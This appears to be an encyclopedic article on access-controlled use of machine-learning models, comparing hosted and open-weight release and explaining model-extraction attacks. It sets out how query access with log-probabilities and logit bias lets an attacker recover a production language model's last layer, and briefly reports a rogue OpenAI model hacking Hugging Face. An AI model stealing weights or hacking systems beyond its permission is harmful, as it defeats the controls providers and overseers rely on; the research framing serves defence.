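# Access-Controlled Use of Machine-Learning Models: Running and Building Models Without Receiving Weights or Training Data

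## What it means to use a model without holding it

People can use a machine-learning model without having a copy of it. They type into a chat window, or their software sends a request over the internet, and the model runs on someone else's computers and returns an answer. *Access-controlled use* is any arrangement in which people can run, adapt or even train a model but cannot download its training data or its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT are the familiar example. Developers can offer biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences, in the same way.

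### Weights, training data and inference

A modern language model is a neural network, a program in which many small calculating units pass numbers to one another in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard account of how weights are set. Developers feed the network examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights (also called parameters) and learned this way to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Leading models now train on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Developers usually then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

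*Inference*, the use of a trained model, requires the weights, the model's code and enough computing power, but not the training data. A developer can therefore publish the weights and withhold the data, as most developers of *open-weight* models (models whose weights anyone may download) do. A hospital might instead want to let outsiders train a model on its patient records without the records leaving the hospital.

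Weights are hard to guard because they are easy to copy. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, worked out what it takes to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte hard drive. Running it at that precision takes at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or 12 for the longest inputs, which cost about $300,000 in total, not including servers. So plenty of people pay a company to host Llama even though they are free to download the weights.

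### One request, from login to log entry

Suppose a travel company's software asks a hosted language model to summarise a customer's complaint. The software joins the complaint to the company's own standing instructions and sends both to the provider's *API*, the interface through which a program sends requests to a hosted model and gets answers back. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, set out the layers that such a request crosses. Providers differ in the order of the checks and in how many they run, but the path goes roughly like this:

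1. Login. The software sends a secret key, and the provider's gateway matches it to an account. The company sees either acceptance or an error. The account record, with its payment details and permissions, stays with the host.
2. Rate limit. The gateway counts the account's recent requests and turns away any above its quota. The company notices this only when it hits the limit. The running count stays with the host.
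3. Input check. A filter compares the request with the provider's content policy. The company may see a refusal; the filter itself and whatever score it gave the request stay behind.
4. Computation. The host's processors split the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and run them through the weights. The result is a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. The company sees the chosen tokens. The weights and the numbers passing between the layers never leave the host's machines.
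5. Output check. Another filter may block or cut the answer before it goes out. The company sees what survives, and the host keeps the rest.
6. Log entry and bill. The host records the request and charges for the tokens it processed. The company sees a total. The host holds the log, which it can search later for signs of misuse.

The scores in the computation step strongly affect what can leak. If $z_i$ is the score, or logit, for token $i$, the token's probability is $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. With three possible tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Some APIs return the logarithms of the largest few probabilities, known as *log-probabilities*. Here they are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with the same gaps between them as between the original logits. A customer who receives log-probabilities therefore learns much more about the model's arithmetic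 than one who receives only the chosen token.

Many recent models write a *reasoning trace*, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Providers often hide or summarise this text, but customers still pay for it. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Sun and others, which found that the hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one and that customers cannot verify the count.

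The travel company learns almost nothing about the model, while the host receives the complaint, the customer's name and the company's instructions in full. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines doesn't have to share any of this information.

### The range of arrangements

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places AI systems on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar scale, with a separate level for fine-tuning through an API. Neither scale has a separate level for an API that returns log-probabilities, or for a secure facility where outsiders train models on data they may not remove. The table adds both and leaves out staged release, which is a timetable for moving between rows.

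| Arrangement | What an outsider can do | Who holds the weights | Who holds the data | Can the provider withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house only | Read whatever results the developer publishes | Developer | Developer | There is no access to withdraw |
| Chat product | Type requests and read answers | Developer or its hosting company | Developer has the training data; the host also receives users' inputs | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
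| API, text only | Send requests from their own software | Developer or its hosting company | As for a chat product | Yes |
| API with log-probabilities | The same, and see scores for likely tokens | Developer or its hosting company | As for a chat product | Yes, and it can switch off the scores alone |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Upload examples and use the adapted model | Host, including the adapted version | Developer has the original data; the host receives the customer's examples | Yes, including the adapted version |
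| Secure facility for training on restricted data | Run training code inside and take out checked results | Facility, unless it approves the model's export | The data's custodian | Yes, but not for results or models that have left |
| Download after an application | Run, alter and study the model privately | Developer and every approved applicant | Usually the developer alone | Only for future downloads |
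| Open download | The same, without applying | Anyone who wants them | Usually the developer alone; a few developers publish the data too | No |

How deeply someone can examine a model is separate from whether they hold its weights, though people often confuse the two. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, the last combined with comprehensive information about the model. In principle, a host could let an evaluator examine a model's internal workings on the host's own machines without handing over the weights.

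The sharpest break in the table is between the secure facility and the download after an application. In the rows above that break, the provider decides whether to allow each request and can refuse users it previously allowed. For example, OpenAI (2024) reports that it worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models. If the hackers had held the weights, they could have continued unobserved. This is OpenAI's own account, from a submission to the US government about open weights, but the mechanism is clear.

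With a gated download, the provider decides only once whether to give a user access. Solaiman calls gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloadable systems, because approved researchers can pass the weights to colleagues and the developer cannot fully monitor them. She still counts it as a barrier, which seems fair because vetting keeps out casual users and leaves a record of who applied. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends downloads for credentialed researchers where a model passes safety thresholds and has clear scientific benefit. The same paper gives a reason not to rely on licence terms, which is that military users allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence forbade it.

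Taking a published model down has similar limits. A hosting site can delete the file, which stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, but determined users can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a partial exception, in which anyone may download the weights but the model behaves as an ordinary public model until an authorised user applies a key. The key rearranges a small subset of the weights to unlock restricted abilities. In the paper's tests, the keyed version learned a new language and recalled made-up facts that did not leak into the public version. A developer could therefore publish a model and still restrict some of its abilities. But an authorised user could presumably copy the key as easily as any other file, and the developer would then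 be no more able to withdraw access than with ordinary downloadable weights.

### Who might defeat the arrangement

Access control has to withstand three parties, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

One kind of attacker is a customer who only sends queries. This person sees text and perhaps log-probabilities, and tries to infer the weights, the model's abilities or its training data from them. Zhou and colleagues list 25 classes of attack, 14 of which need only this access. A login check doesn't stop the attacker, who is a paying customer with a valid account, so the host has to rely on limiting what each answer reveals and on spotting odd patterns in the log. Customers who can also upload fine-tuning data have another means of attack, because they can change how the model behaves.

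A thief who breaks into the host's network or recruits an employee can copy the weights file directly, bypassing the interface's rate limits and filters. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The absence of confirmed cases may therefore be partly due to luck or undisclosed thefts.

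When a developer puts its model on rented machines or installs it at a customer's site, the host, meaning whoever runs those machines, could copy the weights. Users face different risks, since a host could read their inputs, overcharge them or secretly serve a cheaper model than the one they are paying for. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from mid-2024 in which Gao and others tested nine companies hosting Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests), the answers followed a different statistical pattern from the one Meta's published weights produce. This doesn't prove dishonesty, as a host might compress a model to save money without thinking it matters. The auditors could run the test only because the Llama weights are public, which gave them reference answers that customers of a closed model don't have.

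### From GPT-2 to "structured access"

Much of the present debate goes back to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. The company announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) but withheld its full weights, dataset and training code because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonations and spam. It published a much smaller version. It conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the full model, but hoped to give the field time to discuss the matter.

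That May, OpenAI adopted the term *staged release* for publishing a family of models gradually, with time between stages to look for effects. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, while selected partners studied the larger models before the public could use them. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November. OpenAI's own study, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), mentions "minimal evidence of misuse" up to then. It is unclear whether the staging prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. OpenAI could not withdraw any of the publicly released versions, because people had been able to download them.

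OpenAI changed course with GPT-3, offering access through an API instead of publishing the weights. In June 2020 it opened the API to a limited group of testers, reviewed each application before it went live, and said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam (OpenAI, 2020). It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too expensive for most people to run, and an API let the company respond to misuse it had failed to predict. Only the last reason is about safety, and commercial and safety motives have been hard to separate ever since.

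Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, named this practice "structured access". Shevlane (2022), *Structured Access*, defines it as controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system in place of its release. The paper distinguishes *use controls*, which govern who may use a system and for what, from *modification and reproduction controls*, which stop users from altering the system or building their own version. Use controls depend on the second kind, because a user who can retrain a model can train the restrictions out of it. The GPT-3 API counts as structured access, but the GPT-2 release does not, because OpenAI chose which files to publish and could not control what people did with them.

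A developer can provide structured access without an interface by sharing only a model's outputs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the AI company DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of the structures of proteins linked to the disease, but at first did not share the model itself. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggested giving more access to researchers who want to study a model's internal workings. They could send their code to the host and receive the results, much as researchers already do with some health records.

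## Three views on who should hold the weights

Shevlane named structured access and recommended it, arguing that developers of potentially dangerous models should host them instead of publishing the weights. Many companies and researchers want developers to publish the weights. A third group would keep the weights on the host's machines but let outsiders do far more with them than send requests. All three camps accept that nobody can recall a published model, but they disagree about how much harm that does and how much outsiders lose when they can't download the weights.

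### Keep powerful models behind an interface

A file of weights is information that people can read, copy and pass on. It is also a tool that, on the right computer, can write an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. A developer who publishes the file gives away both. Shevlane argues that a developer who hosts the model can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens only some rooms of a building.

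Publishing only part of the information doesn't achieve the same thing. A custodian of medical records can share some facts and hold back others, but the same know-how serves good and bad ends, so a recipient knows either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The file was useless on its own, but people who found substitute code online had the entire chatbot.

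Hosting makes it easier to apply use controls, the first of Shevlane's two conditions. Suppose a developer doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses. It could remove medical text from the training data, but that would also make the model less useful to medical students. Or it could vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis, which is only practical if it controls access to the model. OpenAI similarly treated some uses of GPT-3 as generally safe (such as extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (such as spam) and judged the rest case by case (such as writing social media posts). It was wary of open-ended chatbots, but its documentation suggested that one confined to mathematics questions would probably be acceptable. If the builder of a mathematics chatbot later relaxed that restriction, OpenAI could in theory notice, because every prompt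 passed through its machines.

The second condition, control over modification and reproduction, is harder to meet. A customer with no copy of the weights cannot alter them directly, but can still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of queries, which would slow an imitator but might not stop one. He also looks at ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own computer, such as encrypting the weights or making the network so sensitive to changes that fine-tuning ruins it. He calls this "an uphill struggle", but sometimes a necessary one, for example in a self-driving car, which can't rely on an internet connection.

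Much of the case for hosting is that a host can still act when a model's effects appear after release. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane invokes the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them. Some effects depend on what nobody can check before release, such as which other tools people will later combine with the model. A host can respond by narrowing the model's abilities or shutting it off. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, add that careless access can leave decision-makers less aware of how people use a model, and so less prepared for new risks.

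The leading American developers mostly offer their best models only through an interface. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and proprietary models, which would regulate open weights without banning them. These companies also make their money by selling access, which weakens their conduct as evidence for the safety argument.

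Critics object that hosting gives developers too much power. Shevlane has two replies. The first uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. Anyone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how other people use it. If democratising AI means that people decide together how to use it, open release can make that harder, because no collective decision binds someone with a private copy.

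His second reply is that wide availability often helps those who already have power. Selling handcuffs to the public doesn't give the public the power to make arrests, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss. But a host could refuse to serve a government that wants AI for political repression.

Both replies depend on someone other than the developer having a say. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments or independent bodies set standards for who gets access to what, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to minors. Until they do, the developer keeps the power that the critics object to.

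### Release the weights

The best-known academic treatment of open release is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They accept that people will misuse open models, but object that warnings about misuse rarely compare these models with the alternatives. They propose judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what closed models or older tools, such as web search, already allow.

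How much harm release adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scammers would defraud 100 people a month with existing tools, 110 with a hosted model whose filters miss some requests, and 115 with an open model. Release then adds 15 victims a month compared with having no model, but only 5 compared with hosting it. Anyone who assumes the hosted model's filters are perfect will overstate the harm release adds over hosting.

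Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. Their application to sexual images made without the subject's consent shows how they work:

1. Identify the threat. Individuals make fake sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk. Photoshop has long allowed this, and people had already used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to make more than 100,000 such images of women.
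3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removal across several of them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the result easily. There are documented victims.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself. Many of these models run on a phone, so there is no prospect of withdrawing them, but authorities can pursue people who distribute specially adapted versions.
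6. State the uncertainties. Better safeguards on future models would do nothing about those already in circulation.

They concluded that open models add considerable risk here. For software that finds security flaws, they judged the added risk low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they said this doesn't make those studies wrong.

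The judgement about security flaws dates from February 2024 and relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic's warning about Mythos makes that assumption much harder to rely on. The six steps remain usable, but someone would have to repeat them for current models. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the steps don't settle whether to release a model, because they leave out the benefits of release and any unforeseen dangers.

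Advocates of release point to what people can do with a private copy. A hospital or bank can run the model without sending confidential records to another company. It can also keep the same version indefinitely. Providers of closed models regularly retire theirs, which prevents scientists from repeating earlier experiments. Some research is impossible through a filtered interface. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour online, including abusive speech, which most closed models would suppress.

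They also expect more competition among companies that build on models. Training Meta's Llama 2 family took 3.3 million processor-hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A small company that downloads the models avoids that cost. But open weights are unlikely to reduce the market power of the few firms that make the processors.

The American government has adopted much of this case. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* commits it to a supportive environment for open models, citing their value to start-ups that don't want to depend on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data, and academic research. The plan also argues on strategic grounds that open models could become global standards and should therefore be American. Developers still decide whether to release their models' weights. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, the White House told AI companies that its voluntary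 safety tests would not cover open-weight models.

The industry's fullest statement of the case for open weights is a letter from July 2026. Its 32 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers increasingly have, and that a few closed models could become single points of failure.

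The signatories had a recent example: a rogue OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed ones restrict cybersecurity work. A hosted service with a special login for vetted defenders might have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face already had such a login. The signatories aren't disinterested, since Nvidia, for one, sells processors to whoever runs the models.

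The broadest argument for releasing weights concerns concentration of power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg contrasts AI that a few institutions control with AI that "empowers everyone". Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* quotes him as finding it "inherently problematic" to think that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path. Kapoor and colleagues argue more specifically that someone has to decide what a model may say, and that the developer of a closed model decides for everybody. Users of an open model gain only a freedom, in Shevlane's terms, but it lets them change the developer's rules for themselves.

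Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, with the essay and said it would later release those of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also said that independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases, so he too leaves room to withhold a model. Business Standard names the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leaders in open weights. Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral told CNN in *Open vs. closed* (2026) that companies in regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models because these let them build security tools around their own needs.

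### Widen access without download

A researcher who asks for the weights usually wants to do something particular with them. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, propose that hosts start from the task and give outside researchers "minimally sufficient access", the least that lets them do their work. They sort what a researcher might need into five groups:

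- *Sampling* means sending inputs and collecting outputs, perhaps with the scores for each possible token.
- *Fine-tuning* may use supervised examples, rewards or a training objective of the researcher's own.
- *Inspecting* means reading the model's internal numbers, such as its weights or the *activations* that pass between layers as it processes a particular input.
- *Modifying* means changing those numbers to see what happens.
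- *Background information* includes the training data, copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training, and related models of different sizes.

Researchers may not need a copy of the weights to study a model. Measuring how often a model gives false answers may require only sampling, while studying what happens inside the network when it does so requires access to the activations, and perhaps permission to alter them. Bucknall and Trager found that insufficient access often limits research. They recommend a separate *research API* for trusted researchers, with stronger security than an ordinary API because it exposes more. Their design also keeps older versions available, which addresses one complaint about hosted models.

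The same thinking applies to data. Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a community that develops privacy tools, and his co-authors call their version *structured transparency*. Shevlane quotes their definition: a system has this property to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. Shevlane gives the example of an airport sniffer dog, which signals whether a bag contains explosives without anyone having to see what else is in it.

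The search for explosives corresponds to a researcher's question about a model. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a social network's recommendation model favours one political party. Under a structured arrangement, the auditor writes a program to test this, the company runs it against the model and its data, and the auditor receives the totals but no user's records. Shevlane reports in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that Twitter began working with OpenMined to let outside groups audit its models and datasets in a structured way.

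Structured transparency concerns what people learn, while structured access concerns what they can do. A custodian of sensitive data needs both, because a person who trains a model on restricted records uses the data and may learn something from the result.

The American government promotes open weights but supports controlled access for data. The same 2025 plan proposes secure computing environments at two federal science agencies, where people could use restricted government data for AI. These positions are consistent, because a government can want weights to circulate freely and still refuse to release tax or medical records.

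Supporters of this third view often say that "open or closed" is the wrong question. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish *release*, whether a developer makes something available, from *access*, whether people can actually use it. Access depends on money, hardware, how easy the software is to operate, and whether the model suits the task, for example by handling the user's language. A university that can't afford a dozen H100 processors may get more out of a well-designed hosted service than out of the Llama 3.1 weights. Easier access can also increase the risk of harm, since a simple interface lets malicious people use an open model they couldn't have set up themselves.

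Kembery and Reed use the term *access regime* for the complete set of permissions a developer gives to different groups. In their example, a government safety institute receives the weights, trusted researchers can fine-tune the model through an API, and the public gets a chat window. They warn against restricting access too much as well as too little. If access is too restricted, researchers who can't study a model may discover its dangers later, the public may lose valuable applications, and fewer people may make the decisions about advanced AI.

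Shevlane proposes taking some of those decisions away from developers through a central service that would host models from many organisations, with expert staff applying common standards about who can do what. The service would also help university laboratories, which may not be able to afford their own secure hosting system. His work therefore supports both this view and the first, which differ mainly in emphasis. He wants hosted services to recover some of the advantages of open release, but he starts from the need to prevent misuse, while Bucknall and Trager start from what researchers need.

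People in the other two camps have reasons to hesitate about a research API. Every additional internal number a host reveals might help someone reconstruct the model, so a cautious developer will want to know how much it can safely reveal. Advocates of release will point out that the researcher still needs permission, and that the host can refuse a project likely to embarrass it or watch the work in progress. A research API also doesn't help a bank that doesn't want its customers' details on another company's computers.

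The "false choice" argument also has a limit. A developer can offer many levels of access to a hosted model, but it must still make a yes-or-no decision about letting the public download the weights, and this is the only access decision it can't reverse.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. No experiment can establish whether each person's freedom to use a tool matters more than a common say over its use. But much of the argument rests on claims that evidence can support or undermine:

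1. Can a customer recover the weights by sending queries? If so, hosting fails Shevlane's second condition, and deeper access for researchers becomes harder to defend.
2. Can a customer copy a model's abilities without recovering its weights? An imitation that works as well as the original would defeat the purpose of hiding the file.
3. Can a host detect and block copying? Limits that stop an imitator may also obstruct honest customers, including the researchers whom the third camp wants to help.
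4. Can a host protect the weights from thieves, and can a developer protect them from whoever runs its rented machines? A stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one, and the thief may be the last person the developer would have approved.
5. Can people train useful models on data that they can't download? The case for withholding data is much easier to accept if science can continue without copies.
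6. Does a finished model reveal its training data? If it does, a custodian who guards the records must also control the models that people train on them.
7. How much can people adapt and study a model without holding its weights? Advocates of release say that important work requires a private copy, while supporters of research APIs expect to accommodate most of it.
8. Can anyone decide reliably and fairly who gets access, and to how much? The first and third views both depend on this, and the fear of concentrated power is partly a prediction that developers will do it badly.
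9. What does restriction achieve if open models of similar ability follow within months? The delay may give defenders time to prepare, or it may cost honest users more than it costs attackers.

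## Whether weights can be recovered through queries

A model's weights determine its answers, so a customer who collects enough answers can sometimes work out the weights from them. This is one form of *model extraction*. The other is training an imitation on the answers, which doesn't require finding the weights. Recovering the weights is easy for the simplest models. For large language models, researchers have recovered a single layer, through interfaces that providers have since restricted.

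### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, shows how answers can determine weights. The model multiplies each feature of the input $x$ by a weight, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and converts the total into a probability $p$. The conversion is easy to reverse:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The customer chooses $x$ and sees $p$, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with $d$ features has $d$ weights and a bias, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them all.

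Suppose a lender hosts a model that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. It uses two features: whether the person has a steady job and whether they have ever missed a payment. The weights are (2, −1) and the bias is 0.5, but the customer doesn't know this and sends three queries:

- For (0, 0), the model returns 0.622. The left side of the equation is then about 0.5, and since both features are zero, this must be the bias.
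- For (1, 0), it returns 0.924, which gives 2.5. Subtracting the bias leaves 2, the first weight.
- For (0, 1), it returns 0.378, which gives −0.5. Subtracting the bias leaves −1, the second weight.

The customer now has the entire model and need never pay for another prediction.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried to recover models from commercial services through queries, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The price of the attack doesn't depend on how much training data the owner used, so copying a model that was expensive to train can cost just as little.

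The service BigML let users sell predictions from decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions and have no equation to solve. But BigML also returned a confidence value that often differed from branch to branch. The researchers used this value to label the branch an input had reached, then varied one feature at a time to find where the label changed. They reconstructed a credit-scoring tree exactly with 1,150 queries.

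They also attacked kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model that keeps some of its training examples as parameters. Anyone who recovers the parameters therefore recovers some of the training data too. In this attack, solving for the parameters produced recognisable images of digits from the training set.

Neural networks are harder to recover because their equations aren't linear. Tramèr and colleagues had to search for parameters that fit the model's outputs, and such a search can find parameters that differ from the originals but behave almost identically. For a network with 2,225 parameters, about a millionth the size of a small language model, 11,125 queries (five per parameter) produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

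### From scores to the last layer

A language model's last step is linear, like the inside of a logistic regression. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, $h$. The last layer multiplies this by a table of weights, $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits:

$$z = Wh$$

The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, it has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The vector of 32,000 logits is therefore always a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of $W$.

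A language model's customer neither chooses nor sees $h$, unlike the lender's customer, who chose $x$. In March 2024, two groups showed that the logits still reveal the length of $h$ and a good deal about $W$ (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*; Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*).

A toy model with five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers is enough to see why. The customer sees only the logits in the last three columns:

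| Token | Its row of $W$ | Prompt 1, $h$ = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, $h$ = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, $h$ = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

For every token, the answer to the third prompt equals the answer to the second minus the answer to the first. Any further prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two columns. The smallest number of columns that can be mixed to produce all the others is called the *rank*. Here it is two, the length of the hidden vector. In general, $Q = WH$, where $Q$ is the table of responses and $H$ is the table of hidden vectors. The rank of $Q$ can't exceed the length of the hidden vector, and reaches it once the customer has sent enough varied prompts.

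Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of others. Both groups therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table into independent patterns and measures the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after the last real pattern. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model, Carlini and colleagues found that the number of sizeable patterns grew with each query until it reached 2,048, the true length of the model's hidden vector. Their estimates were within one of the true length for five of six open models. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, appeared to have 757 dimensions instead of 768 because the other 11 contributed too little to show up at ordinary precision.

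The table of responses also reveals $W$, but in the wrong coordinates. In the toy case, the customer can simply use the first two columns of answers as a substitute for $W$, which gives token A the row (1, 3). If the customer then describes the third prompt by the vector (−1, 1), the substitute reproduces its logits perfectly. But A's real row is (1, 0). The substitute equals $WG$, where

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

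has the two unseen hidden vectors as its columns.

More queries won't reveal $G$. For any invertible matrix $S$, $(WS)(S^{-1}h) = Wh$, so a model with $WS$ as its last layer and suitably adjusted earlier layers would give the same answers to every prompt. Most language models rescale their hidden vectors, which narrows the possibilities to rotations and reflections and roughly halves the number of unknowns, but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to exploit this. They suggest that rounding might also help, because providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits and perhaps only one version of $W$ would consist of properly rounded numbers. Problems of this type are computationally hard in general, though some instances may be easy.

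### The attack on commercial models

No provider was known to return all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and its *logit bias* setting let customers add a number of their choice to the logits of particular tokens, for example to discourage an unwanted word. A customer could combine the two features to recover every logit.

Suppose a token's logit is 5 below that of the likeliest token, too low to appear in the top five. The attacker adds a bias of 10. The token now leads by 5, so the API returns log-probabilities for both tokens, and these differ by 5. Subtracting the bias from that lead gives −5, the true gap. Each query can reveal four such gaps, with the likeliest token as a fixed reference. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for one prompt, and the attacker needs thousands of prompts.

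This sounds expensive, but a query could be only a couple of tokens long. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
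| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five lengths. The recovered layers of ada and babbage were nearly identical to the real ones after the researchers accounted for the unknown $G$. They chose not to extract the last layers of the other three models, to protect the weights.

Before publishing, the group told every provider it knew to be vulnerable. It deleted its data on the OpenAI models and, at the company's request, kept the two gpt-3.5 lengths secret. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

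Finlayson and colleagues made their own estimate for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs in February 2024, and the sizes of the patterns dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true length was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the count. Since most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. This second guess depends on the first, and they acknowledge that the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters at a time.

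### What the scores reveal about updates

The same structure gives each model a kind of fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues define a model's *image* as the set of all outputs its last layer can produce. They tested the idea on Pythia 70M, a small open model whose developers had saved copies at successive stages of training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's image, but not the images of the copies saved just before and after it.

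A customer who records a model's image, and its logits for a few fixed prompts, can repeat the measurement later and draw conclusions:

- If neither has changed, the provider hasn't updated the model.
- If the logits have changed but the image hasn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction that it adds to every prompt, or retrained only the earlier layers.
- If the image has changed in only a few directions, the provider may have used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights. The researchers left the search for an efficient test to others.
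- If the whole image has changed, the provider has retrained the model more thoroughly.

Auditors can check the Llama hosts against published weights. Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, but they could compare its outputs with their own earlier measurements. This would reveal an unannounced change, although it couldn't show that the provider had served the advertised model in the first place.

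A later paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), describes a second fingerprint, based on the high-dimensional ellipse on which a model's outputs lie. The fingerprint can identify an output's source with high certainty, even if the provider never meant to sign the output. Checking it also requires log-probabilities.

### Why one layer is not a working model

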